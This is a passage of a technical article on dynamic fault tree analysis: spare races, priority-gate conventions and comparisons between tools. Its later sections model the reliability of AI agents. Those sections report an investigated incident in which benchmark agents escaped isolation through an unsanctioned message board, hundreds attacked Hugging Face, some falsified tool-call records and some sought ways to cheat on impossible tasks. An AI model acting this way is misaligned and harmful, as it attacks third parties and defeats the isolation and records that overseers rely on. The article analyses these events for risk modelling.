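The two cabinets are a hard case for splitting because the only level between a working system and system failure is one failed cabinet. In nearly all runs that reach this level, the relay cabinet has failed, and system failure then requires a single event with probability 10⁻⁷. Even with 1,000 copies of such a run, there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that any of them ends in system failure. Importance sampling can handle such sudden jumps because it can raise the probability of the jump itself.

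A score based only on the number of failures would also treat the two cabinets alike. The program would then make almost all its copies after relay failures, even though system failure is about 10,000 times as likely after a high-voltage failure. With a poor importance function, the estimate remains unbiased, but the copying brings little or no gain.

Path-ZVA has difficulty with systems whose reliability comes from many redundant parts rather than from very reliable ones. Reijsbergen and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the number of states to explore can become huge, and can grow as 2ᵏ if a system with different components fails after k component failures. The second is that the shortest paths to failure may not contribute most of the failure probability. For example, if ε is 0.1 and there is one path with probability ε³ and fifty with probability ε⁴, the longer paths have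 a combined probability of 0.005, five times that of the shortest path. A simulator that concentrates on the shortest path will sample the longer ones too rarely.

In trees with dynamic gates, a poor choice of failure rates for importance sampling can also make the required order of failures rare. According to *Rare-Event Estimation for Dynamic Fault Trees*, an earlier proposal ignored the order of failures, so its formulas hold only for static trees. If a simulator makes the right-hand input of a priority-AND gate fail nine times as fast as the left-hand one, and there are no repairs, the inputs can fail in the order that triggers the gate in at most a tenth of the runs.

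For large industrial systems, *Adaptive Importance Sampling Based on Fault Tree Analysis* (2024) builds formulas for π from the minimal cut sets and the minimal path sets, instead of searching for shortest paths. Minimal path sets are the smallest sets of components that keep the system working. The program then adjusts the formulas with the cross-entropy method, using failures from earlier runs to choose better probabilities for later runs. The paper's approach also covers systems whose physical quantities change continuously, and the paper applies it to a realistic system from the nuclear industry. Reijsbergen and colleagues left cross-entropy methods out of their comparison because they consider them heuristic.

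## A pump system with a contested spare: why tools give different answers

In one CORAL benchmark system, two pumps share a spare, and a single event can disable both pumps. Their spare gates then need the spare at the same instant, and the tree doesn't specify which gate gets it. CORAL therefore returned an interval. According to Katoen and Stoelinga, the unreliability lies between 0.00586 and 0.00598, depending on which gate gets the spare.

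This contest is called a spare race. Neither outcome has an assigned probability, so Boudali and colleagues argue that some dynamic fault trees can't be treated as ordinary Markov chains. A program that settles the race by a fixed rule returns only one number from the interval of possible results.

This hardly matters for the pump system. The upper end is only 2 per cent above the lower one, so an engineer can use 0.00598 as a safe value. The effect can be much larger in other trees.

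### A race that changes the result ninefold

*One Net Fits All* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2018) uses a small tree with the same kind of race. Components A and B each have a spare gate, and the two gates share the spare C. An event X disables A and B together. The top event is a priority-AND gate with A's spare gate on the left and B's on the right, so the system fails only if A's gate fails first.

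Suppose X occurs while everything works. If the left-hand gate gets C, the right-hand gate fails at once. This is the wrong order, so the system can never fail. If the right-hand gate gets C, the left-hand gate fails at once, and the system fails when C does.

To put numbers on this, let C be a cold spare and let A, B, C and X each have a rate of 0.001 per hour. Three kinds of sequence lead to system failure:

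| Sequence | Probability by 100 hours |
| --- | --- |
| A fails, then C, then B fails or X occurs | 0.00027 |
| B fails, then A fails or X occurs, then C fails | 0.00028 |
| X occurs, the right-hand gate gets C, then C fails | 0.00438 |

The last value assumes that the right-hand gate always wins the race. With λ = 0.001, it is

(1 − e^(−3λt))/3 − e^(−λt) (1 − e^(−2λt))/2.

The unreliability at 100 hours is therefore 0.00055 if the left-hand gate always gets the spare and 0.00494 if the right-hand gate always does. A program that chooses between the gates at random with equal probability would report 0.00275.

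A real changeover circuit probably has a fixed order, and an engineer who looks it up can discard the other values in the interval, so the interval doesn't describe random variation between real systems. With an ordinary AND gate at the top, the race wouldn't matter, because after X the system would fail when C does, whichever gate was using C. Junges and colleagues note that in many trees the open choices don't affect standard measures such as reliability.

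### Ties at a priority gate

Programs can also give different results for a tree without spares. Katoen (2023), in *Verification Conquers Fault Tree Analysis*, gives an example with two components, A with a failure rate of 0.1 and B with a rate of 0.5. A priority-AND gate has an OR gate over A and B as its left input and B as its right input. DFTCalc computes an unreliability of 0.0175 at time 1, while Storm computes 0.3935.

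The difference arises when B fails while A still works. B's failure has to reach both the OR gate and the priority-AND gate. If the program updates the OR gate first, both inputs of the priority-AND gate have failed when it checks that gate. The program treats this as a tie, and the gate fails. If the program updates the priority-AND gate first, it records the right input as failing before the left one, and the gate can never fail.

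Storm always updates a gate's inputs before the gate itself. The system then fails whenever B does, with probability

1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.3935.

With the other order, A has to fail before B. The integral for a two-input priority gate gives

1 − e^(−0.5) − (0.5/0.6) (1 − e^(−0.6)) = 0.0175.

Both published values thus follow exactly from the two orders, and neither is a numerical error. Junges and colleagues add that DFTCalc's underlying model allows either order. DFTCalc's full answer would then be the interval from 0.0175 to 0.3935, and Katoen quotes the lower end.

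The result also depends on how the priority-AND gate treats simultaneous failures. An inclusive gate fails if its inputs fail simultaneously, while an exclusive one doesn't. Making the gate exclusive would also reduce Storm's result to 0.0175. If independent components have continuous failure times, simultaneous failures have probability zero and the two versions agree. They differ only when one event makes several inputs fail at once.

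The right version of the gate depends on the system. In the first section's example, a switch must turn on a backup when the primary unit fails. If lightning destroys the switch and the primary at the same time, the backup stays off and the system fails, so the gate should be inclusive.

### Instant or delayed dependencies

The following file describes another tree with the same two components. The priority-AND gate now has A on the left and B on the right, and a functional dependency makes A fail when B does.

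```
toplevel "Z";
"Z" pand "A" "B";
"D" fdep "B" "A";
"A" lambda=0.1;
"B" lambda=0.5;
```

If the dependency takes effect before the program checks the priority-AND gate, A and B fail together, an inclusive gate fails, and the unreliability at time 1 is 0.3935. If the program checks the gate first, B has failed before A and the unreliability is 0.0175.

The next table gives the rules that Junges and colleagues attribute to the models behind the three programs, and the results that follow from these rules. The results were calculated by hand, assuming inclusive gates.

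| | Galileo | DFTCalc | Storm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of updating gates | inputs first | any order | inputs first |
| Functional dependencies take effect | before gates | at any point | after gates |
| Winner of a spare race | chosen at random | left open | left open |
| Tree with the spare race, 100 hours | 0.00275 | 0.00055 to 0.00494 | 0.00055 to 0.00494 |
| Tree with the OR gate, time 1 | 0.3935 | 0.0175 to 0.3935 | 0.3935 |
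| Tree with the dependency, time 1 | 0.3935 | 0.0175 to 0.3935 | 0.0175 |

Replacing a functional dependency with OR gates, as the first section suggested, is safe below static gates, but below a priority gate it can change the order in which the program registers the failures. The last two rows compare the tree with the dependency to the tree with the OR gate. Under Storm's rules, the replacement raises the unreliability from 0.0175 to 0.3935.

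Junges and colleagues obtain all these variants from a single Petri net for each tree. When B fails in the tree with the OR gate, one transition can mark the OR gate as failed and another can mark the priority-AND gate as fail-safe. The transition with the higher priority fires first. Changing the convention requires changing only the priorities and the rule for choosing between transitions of equal priority. Users can export this net from Storm and inspect it in a graphical editor, as Storm's *GSPN semantics for DFTs* explains.

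Some trees have no consistent interpretation if triggered failures count as simultaneous with their triggers. For example, suppose a gate fails only if A fails strictly before B, and the gate's failure triggers B's. When A fails, the gate fails, and so does B. But if A and B failed simultaneously, the gate should not have failed, and nothing would have triggered B. Junges and colleagues propose excluding such trees as ill-formed.

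### When a gate claims its spare

A spare can itself contain a spare gate. Junges and colleagues discuss a communication system with two radios, the second of which is a standby for the first. Each radio has an antenna and a power adaptor, and a single battery can replace either adaptor.

Suppose the standby radio's adaptor fails. Under early claiming, that radio reserves the battery immediately, even though it is not yet in use. Under late claiming, it reserves the battery only when it has to take over.

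If the standby radio's antenna then fails, that radio is useless. With early claiming, the standby radio still holds the battery, so the system fails as soon as the first radio's adaptor does. With late claiming, the first radio can switch to the battery. Suppose the adaptor and the battery each have a failure rate of 0.001 per hour in use, the battery is a cold spare, and the first radio's antenna is ignored. The probability that the system fails within 100 hours of the standby antenna's failure is then 0.0952 under early claiming and 0.0047 under late claiming.

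Late claiming also leaves open whether a dormant spare gate with no usable component left fails immediately or only when the system activates it. The choice can change the order of failures, and therefore the result of a priority gate higher up. Junges and colleagues say that existing definitions support nested spares and late claiming poorly.

### Published comparisons

Few published comparisons give the values that several programs calculated for the same tree. The values in the table come from Katoen and Stoelinga, except for the last row, which is Katoen's example.

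| Model | Program | Unreliability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cascaded priority-AND system | Galileo | 0.00135 |
| | CORAL | 0.00135 |
| Parallel processor, four processors per group | Galileo | 0.01922 |
| | CORAL | 0.01922 |
| Parallel processor, variant A | Galileo | 0.0167 |
| | CORAL | 0.0167 |
| Cardiac assist system | Galileo | 0.65790 |
| | CORAL | 0.65790 |
| Pump system with a spare race | CORAL | 0.00586 to 0.00598 |
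| Priority-AND gate over an OR gate | DFTCalc | 0.0175 |
| | Storm | 0.3935 |

Galileo has no value for the pump system because, according to Katoen and Stoelinga, it doesn't support nondeterminism. (Its run time for variant A of the parallel processor is the same to the second as for the version above it, 13,111 seconds, so part of that row may be a copying error.)

Galileo and CORAL agree on every model that both solved. This is good evidence that they do the arithmetic correctly, but little evidence about their conventions, because these trees contain almost no ambiguities that a convention would have to resolve. The groups in the cascaded system share no components and have no common triggers, so they can't fail at the same instant. In the parallel processor, a failed network element disables one processor in each group, but every group has its own spare and the gates above are static.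 The cardiac system's functional dependency disables both processors at once, and they belong to the same spare gate.

A stricter tolerance, smaller time steps or more simulation runs reduce numerical error, but they would not remove the gap between 0.0175 and 0.3935, which comes from a difference in conventions. If such a gap is small, numerical error can hide it. Two programs that are each accurate to within 0.0001 can differ by 0.0002, which is more than the width of the pump system's interval.

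Some apparent disagreements come from mistakes in the inputs or their labels. For the cardiac system, the misstated mission time noted earlier probably explains why DFTCalc's published value is 0.0460 and CORAL's is 0.6579. A quick hand calculation can catch an error this large.

A program can also deviate from the definition it is meant to implement. Junges and colleagues report that a published algorithm, supposedly implementing Galileo's formal definition, gives different results when a gate triggers a functional dependency. This is an error in the algorithm, or at least in the claim that it matches the definition, rather than a legitimate choice of convention.

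It isn't always clear why tools disagree. In the semi-Markov comparison, Galileo's result for the nine-component tree was well below that of simulation. Sampling noise can't explain the gap, because another method agreed closely with the simulation. To find the cause, one would have to check the input files and compare the order of events in individual runs.

### What FFORT standardises

A shared collection of input files removes at least one source of disagreement. Ruijters, Budde and colleagues (2019) created FFORT, the Fault Tree Forest, to provide a large, open benchmark suite for this purpose. It now also includes attack trees, which describe how an attacker can reach a goal, and models that combine Boolean logic with Markov processes. The University of Twente publishes the structure of each model, results from earlier analyses and statistics in a public repository, and invites researchers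 to submit their own models.

The files use an extended version of Galileo's text format. The format description for FFORT specifies how to write each gate, failure rate and dormancy factor, and adds repairs, inspections and components that wear out in stages. It also specifies some behavior, such as the order in which a spare gate tries its inputs. The components under a functional dependency fail at the same time as their trigger.

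The format's description doesn't define which gate gets a contested spare or whether a priority-AND gate fails when its inputs fail simultaneously. The five-line file above, though valid, can therefore produce either 0.0175 or 0.3935. The rule that dependent components fail at the same time as their trigger doesn't determine the result, because the result then depends on how the gate treats simultaneous failures.

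The format can create ties even between independent components. A component can have a fixed probability of failure instead of a failure rate, and any failure then occurs at time zero. If two such components each have a failure probability of 0.1 and both fail, they fail simultaneously. A priority-AND gate over them therefore has a failure probability of 0.01 if it is inclusive and 0 if it is exclusive.

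Capitalization can cause trouble too. In the sample file that accompanies the description, a gate refers to a component as "Hw", but the line that defines it uses "HW". A case-sensitive program wouldn't find the component.

Katoen reports a comparison of Storm, DFTCalc and the simulator DFTRES on 369 FFORT benchmarks, in which Storm solved more in one second than either of the others did in an hour. The comparison measures speed, so a tree can count as solved by two programs even if they apply different conventions and compute different probabilities.

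## AI agents that fail over many steps: whether their models can be solved

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step the model writes a command, and a program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads before the next step. An error in step 5 may do no harm until step 40, and perhaps only if a check has stopped working in the meantime. Dynamic fault trees can describe such sequences. For example, a priority-AND gate can represent a test that breaks before a bug appears, a spare gate a fallback search tool, and a functional dependency a misread instruction that spoils all later work.

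As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a dynamic fault tree of a language-model agent. The closest work, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), combines the failures of several agents and a voter in a static failure expression. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) instead tests how well language models follow fault trees when diagnosing malfunctions. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), work on catastrophic risks from AI usually conveys uncertainty through narratives and scenarios rather than explicit probabilities. Two simple models can still show how large the state spaces would be.

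### One agent with persistent facts

Suppose an agent takes s steps, and m yes-or-no facts about its work persist from one step to the next, such as whether it has misread the request, deleted a file or broken a test. A state consists of the step number and the truth value of each fact, so there are at most s × 2ᵐ states.

| Steps | Facts | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 10 | 51,200 |
| 500 | 10 | 512,000 |
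| 50 | 20 | 52,428,800 |
| 50 | 40 | about 5.5 × 10¹³ |

The size of the Markov chain depends far more on how many facts the agent's earlier steps leave behind than on how many steps it runs. Ten times as many steps make the chain ten times as large, but each added fact doubles it, so ten more facts make it 1,024 times as large. With 40 facts, storing even one transition per state would take about 880 terabytes.

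If the probabilities are the same at every step, the states don't have to include the step number. Ten facts then give 1,024 states, and the program multiplies by the transition probabilities 50 times, once per step, as it does for each tick in uniformisation. Forty facts would still give about 10¹² states.

Splitting the facts into modules would help much more. If the 40 facts formed four independent groups of ten, four chains of 51,200 states each would replace the single chain of 5.5 × 10¹³ states. Independence is hard to justify for a language model, because it reads the accumulated text before each step and any fact recorded there can influence what it does next. For instance, a misread request can make both a deleted file and a broken test more likely.

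### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI ran a cybersecurity benchmark on tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of them found a way to communicate and later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

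A minimal model gives each agent one of three statuses: working alone, using the board, or taking part in the attack. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number with each status matters, as with the identical sensors of the railway crossing. The model then has 1,202 × 1,201 / 2 = 721,801 states, about a seventh as many as the largest vehicle guidance chain. If the model represents each agent separately, it has 3¹²⁰⁰ states, a number with 573 digits.

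If the agents had stayed isolated, each would have been a module with its own small Markov chain. The message board connected them all, so only symmetry can keep the model small.

The evidence for symmetry is mixed. Wijk and colleagues found that about 95 per cent of the agents were instances of one internal OpenAI model and about 5 per cent were instances of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the agents took on different roles. One coordinator sent an estimated 10 per cent of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Others acted as recruiters and looked for agents with little of their budget left.

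The next table shows how such differences affect the number of states, assuming 1,200 agents.

| What the model distinguishes | States |
| --- | --- |
| Three statuses, all agents interchangeable | 721,801 |
| Three statuses, with 1,140 agents of one AI model and 60 of the other | 1.2 billion |
| Three statuses, with ten coordinators tracked individually | 42 billion |
| Five statuses, all agents interchangeable | 87 billion |
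| Three statuses and ten budget levels, all agents interchangeable | about 3 × 10⁵⁸ |
| Three statuses, every agent tracked individually | about 3.5 × 10⁵⁷² |

Five statuses is a reasonable number. Wijk and colleagues' chart of the incident distinguishes agents that haven't yet found the board, have only read it, have written to it, are attacking, or have stopped attacking. The number of active agents also changed during the incident. OpenAI launched more on 10 and 11 July, and by the morning of 12 July many runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators identified. To represent these changes, a three-status model would need two more statuses, for agents that have not started and agents that have finished.

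### An open-ended list of failures

A fault tree can only contain failures that someone has thought of. Researchers have started to list the ways agents fail. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes one such list, MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025 with a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated execution traces (records of an agent's steps) from seven multi-agent frameworks. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (2026), Sebin, Jha and colleagues applied MAST to agents that handle incidents in IT systems.

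Treating each of the 14 failure modes as either present or absent would give an easily solved model with 819,200 states over 50 steps. But the choice of modes depends on where researchers look. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, compared 397 failure records from academic literature with 1,196 from GitHub. The academic records emphasised planning, reasoning and knowledge, while the GitHub records were mostly about execution, tools and infrastructure. Li and colleagues caution that some of the difference may come from what people can observe and choose to report. An analyst who relied on either source alone would probably leave out or underestimate failures that are common in the other.

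A long list can also miss rare failures. If 1,600 traces were a random sample of an agent's work and none showed a particular failure, that failure could still occur in almost 0.2 per cent of runs, by the 3/N rule for simulations without failures. In a service with a million runs a day, it might then occur almost 1,900 times a day.

OpenAI, at least, could have anticipated the message board. Wijk and colleagues mention an OpenAI presentation, according to which agents had used unsanctioned boards during training since May. Foreseeing how several conditions will combine is harder. By the benchmark's own estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of its targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, shared infrastructure let them find one another, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. An analyst can put these conditions under an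 AND gate afterwards, but none of them is a component failure in the usual sense. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues more generally that hazards can arise from interactions even when no component has failed, so methods based on component failures are incomplete.

### Agents that fail together

Copies of a language model have the same weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Random sampling can make them act differently, but they tend to have difficulty with the same things. METR has run many agents several times on the same software tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome for 83 per cent of agent-task pairs. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 per cent.

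This matters for designs in which several agents do the same task and vote. *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses a beta-factor model, in which a fixed share of each agent's failures come from a cause that makes all the agents fail at once, and the rest are independent. In the table, each agent fails with probability 0.1, the majority decides, and the voter never fails. The table compares fully independent failures with a case in which an illustrative 30 per cent of each agent's failures have a shared cause.

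| Agents | System failure, independent | System failure, 30 per cent shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| 9 | 0.0009 | 0.030 |

With nine agents, assuming independence understates the failure probability by a factor of more than thirty. Adding agents cannot bring the failure probability below 0.03, the probability of the shared cause. The system also cannot be more reliable than the voter, the rule that combines the answers. *More Agents, More Reliable?* also points out that treating any two failures among three agents as a system failure is a conservative approximation of the actual vote.

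A fault tree can represent a shared cause with one extra basic event, which hardly enlarges the Markov chain. Errors that pass from agent to agent are harder to include. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how one agent may accept another's mistake as a valid premise and build on it, so that a small error grows at each stage. Agents connected in this way cannot be separate modules.

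The Hugging Face incident shows how treating connected agents as independent can mislead an analyst. Of 1,200 agents, 700 joined the attack. If each had decided independently with a probability of 7/12, the number of participants would have a standard deviation of only 17 and would fall below 600 in only a few cases per billion. But without the board, the number would probably have been close to zero. Once the attack was under way, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined quickly. A Markov chain can include this effect by making the rate of joining depend on how many agents have already joined. That rate is hard to estimate because 1,200 connected agents provide only one observation of how such a group behaves.

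### Failures that agents can undo

Most methods for dynamic fault trees assume that a failed component stays failed, but agents sometimes recover. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares two coding agents that each took 32 steps on the same problem. One explored the code first and eventually passed a test after a series of failed patches. The other started patching immediately and never recovered. For every agent in the study, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14 to 112 per cent. A long run may therefore be a sign that an agent is already in trouble, as well as a cause of failure.

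Leaving out recovery can make a fault tree too optimistic. Suppose that at each step an agent's tests stop detecting bugs with probability 0.004, and the agent writes a bug with probability 0.02. While the tests work, the agent finds and fixes each bug. The run fails if a bug appears after the tests have stopped working. If we treat the steps as continuous time, a priority-AND gate with the tests on the left and the bug on the right fails within 50 steps with probability 0.050. But if the first bug appears while the tests still work, this gate can never fail, even though the agent can write another bug after the tests stop working. Including later bugs raises the probability to 0.069, so the gate understates the risk by more than a quarter.

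An agent's recovery depends partly on whether it notices the failure. *When Tools Fail* (2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that tests how agents recover when their tools malfunction. Recovery rates were 37 per cent lower when a tool returned plausible but wrong results than when it reported an error. As models became larger, their fault tolerance improved 3.66 times more slowly than their general task performance.

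To represent this, each fact needs three values instead of two: no error, an unnoticed error, and a noticed error. Ten such facts over 50 steps have 2,952,450 combinations instead of 51,200, which is still manageable. But with 40 facts, the third value raises the number from 5.5 × 10¹³ to about 6 × 10²⁰. The chain still has no loops, because the step number increases even when the agent repairs something.

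An agent cannot undo some actions even if it notices the error. The non-profit Partnership on AI gives financial transfers and deleted records as examples. A realistic model would therefore need both reversible and irreversible errors, with repair transitions only for the reversible ones.

### Is the failure rate constant?

METR measures agents by their 50 per cent time horizon. An agent with a 100-minute horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human 100 minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's data fits well with a very simple model in which the agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need. Under this model, this agent's success rate halves with every additional 100 minutes of task length. A constant failure rate gives the exponential distribution that most dynamic fault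 trees use.

Ord withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he describes an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull distribution instead. Its shape parameter k is 1 for a constant failure rate, below 1 for a falling rate and above 1 for a rising one. Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every AI model, with most values around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

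The difference is large for short and long tasks, even if the horizon is the same:

| Agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 100 minutes | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on a 10-minute task | 93% | 84% |
| Success on a 200-minute task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on an 800-minute task | 0.4% | 9% |
| Longest task with 99 per cent success | 87 seconds | 5 seconds |

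METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better than the Weibull. The log-logistic's 99 per cent horizon is about 20 times as long as the Weibull's, and Ord concludes that horizons at such high reliability are very uncertain.

Zhao objects that none of these curves can show how an agent's failure rate changes during a task, because different tasks make up different parts of the curve. Suppose the agent fails at a constant rate of 0.03 per minute on half of all tasks, which are hard, and 0.003 per minute on the other half, which are easy. The failure rate calculated from the combined curve still falls, from 0.0165 per minute at the start to 0.0047 at 100 minutes, because almost all the successes at that length are on easy tasks.

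Running each task twice provides the missing information. In this example, a single run succeeds on 39.5 per cent of the 100-minute tasks. Two runs of the same task both succeed in 27.6 per cent of cases, which is also the success rate of single runs on 200-minute tasks. Zhao proves that this match always occurs if every task has a constant rate, provided that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length and the runs are independent given the task. More generally, if S(t) is the success rate at length t, two runs both succeed with probability

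S(2^(1/k) t),

where k now describes the change within a task. If two runs both succeed as often as one run does on a task less than twice as long, k is above 1 and the failure rate rises.

Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. In the main analyses, no AI model had a 95 per cent interval that indicated a falling rate. For the frontier models (horizons of at least 100 minutes), the median estimate of k was about 2.6 in the older release and 1.9 in the newer. In the older release, the intervals for all five frontier models indicated a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times.

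The newer data are less clear. Three of the five frontier models that Zhao could test in this way showed a rising rate. When Zhao included only the tasks that METR had timed with human testers, the result was no longer significant for any of the ten frontier models, even with all pairs of runs. The method also assumes that METR's decisions to rerun tasks were unrelated to their outcomes, which cannot be confirmed from the data. A k above 1 could also mean that the difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs, rather than that errors accumulate during a task. Distinguishing the two would require observing the same task at several lengths.

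A solvable chain can represent either explanation. If errors accumulate, the persistent facts in the first model can represent them. If tasks differ in difficulty, an analyst can solve the chain once for each difficulty level and average the results, so five levels take five times as long. But the two explanations predict different effects from adding a check halfway through a task, and the current data don't show which is correct. The rates are also per minute of human work, while a chain of agent steps needs probabilities per step.

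### Markov chains fitted to traces

The most direct way to estimate probabilities per step is to count what agents do. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses the same kind of state as the first model. Experts choose a set of yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, and a program counts how often an agent moves from one combination of values to another. In a household robot example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 times, which gives an estimated probability of 17 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 11 to 22 per cent. A chain with 1,024 states would need about 188,000 recorded steps, or 184 per state, to reach this modest accuracy, even if the agent visited all the states equally often.

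Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, let a program define the states. It groups similar steps under labels such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry", and then counts the transitions between these labels and to success or failure. The resulting chain gives the probability of success within any number of steps. Before anyone uses it, the fit has to pass two tests:

- The first compares the predicted number of steps to success with the number in the traces.
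- The second checks whether the next label depends only on the current one or also on the one before it, with a penalty for the extra parameters that a longer memory needs.

The second test is necessary. Tran-Truong and Le generated 15 sets of traces in which the next step depended on the previous two steps. The first test accepted all 15 sets, and the second rejected them all.

The method worked well in Tran-Truong and Le's main experiment. They fitted chains to 200 traces for each of seven simulated agent frameworks, and the predicted success curves differed from those of another 200 traces by at most 0.053. However, the traces came from Markov chains with some noise added, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a chain where one exists. It doesn't show that language-model agents behave like Markov chains, and they don't claim it does. A language model can react to anything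 in the text it has accumulated, while a label such as "retry" discards nearly all of that text.

Tran-Truong and Le's results also show how much can depend on the choice of states. For ReAct, a common design that alternates reasoning with tool use, they list the probabilities of success and failure at the next step for each of six states. Given those probabilities, a run eventually succeeds with a probability between 29 and 51 per cent, whatever path it takes through the states. Elsewhere, they give 5.8 per cent for ReAct, from a chain with nine states, and they don't explain the difference.

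Some evidence suggests that a few states can capture useful patterns. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts compact state machines from traces in milliseconds and uses them to predict failures and the next step. Good predictions suggest that agents visit far fewer than 2ᵐ states in practice, though they don't prove the Markov property.

No realistic number of traces would be enough to estimate every transition separately in a model with 40 facts. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), one of the largest studies, analyses 143,209 runs. At 50 steps each, these could visit at most 7.2 million of the 5.5 × 10¹³ states. A fault tree with 40 basic events needs only 40 failure rates and perhaps a few dormancy factors. But this assumes that each failure has its own rate, whatever else has gone wrong, which isn't true of agents that build on their own mistakes.

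In the same study, changing the model, the effort setting or the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its loop) systematically changed how the agents worked. Even combinations with nearly equal success rates worked in reproducibly different ways. These patterns remained recognisable across code repositories and programming languages. Rates measured on one project may therefore be a reasonable starting point for another with the same agent, but they may be wrong after the next model update.

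Traces can also be incomplete or inaccurate. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident estimate that their transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool-call records that agents had falsified. The falsifications they found were small tests, but anyone calculating a failure rate from such records would be assuming that the records are accurate.

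### When running the agent is enough

An analyst can measure a common failure directly, without a fault tree, a list of failures or any assumption about rates. For a failure that occurs in 29 per cent of runs, the sample-size formula gives 384 × 0.71/0.29, so about 940 runs are enough for a precision of ±10 per cent. At ten minutes per run, a hundred agents working in parallel would finish in about an hour and a half.

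The runs have to be independent. If the analyst runs each of 94 tasks ten times and the correlation between outcomes on the same task is 0.5, the margin grows from 10 to about 23 per cent. Using 940 different tasks would be better, if that many are available.

Rare failures take far too long to measure directly. At ten minutes each, the 384 million runs needed to estimate a probability of one in a million would take about 7,300 years of agent time. In a group of connected agents, even a common failure is hard to measure. If an incident like the one at Hugging Face occurred in 29 per cent of experiments with tens of thousands of agents each, an analyst would need 940 of those experiments to estimate that figure to within 10 per cent.
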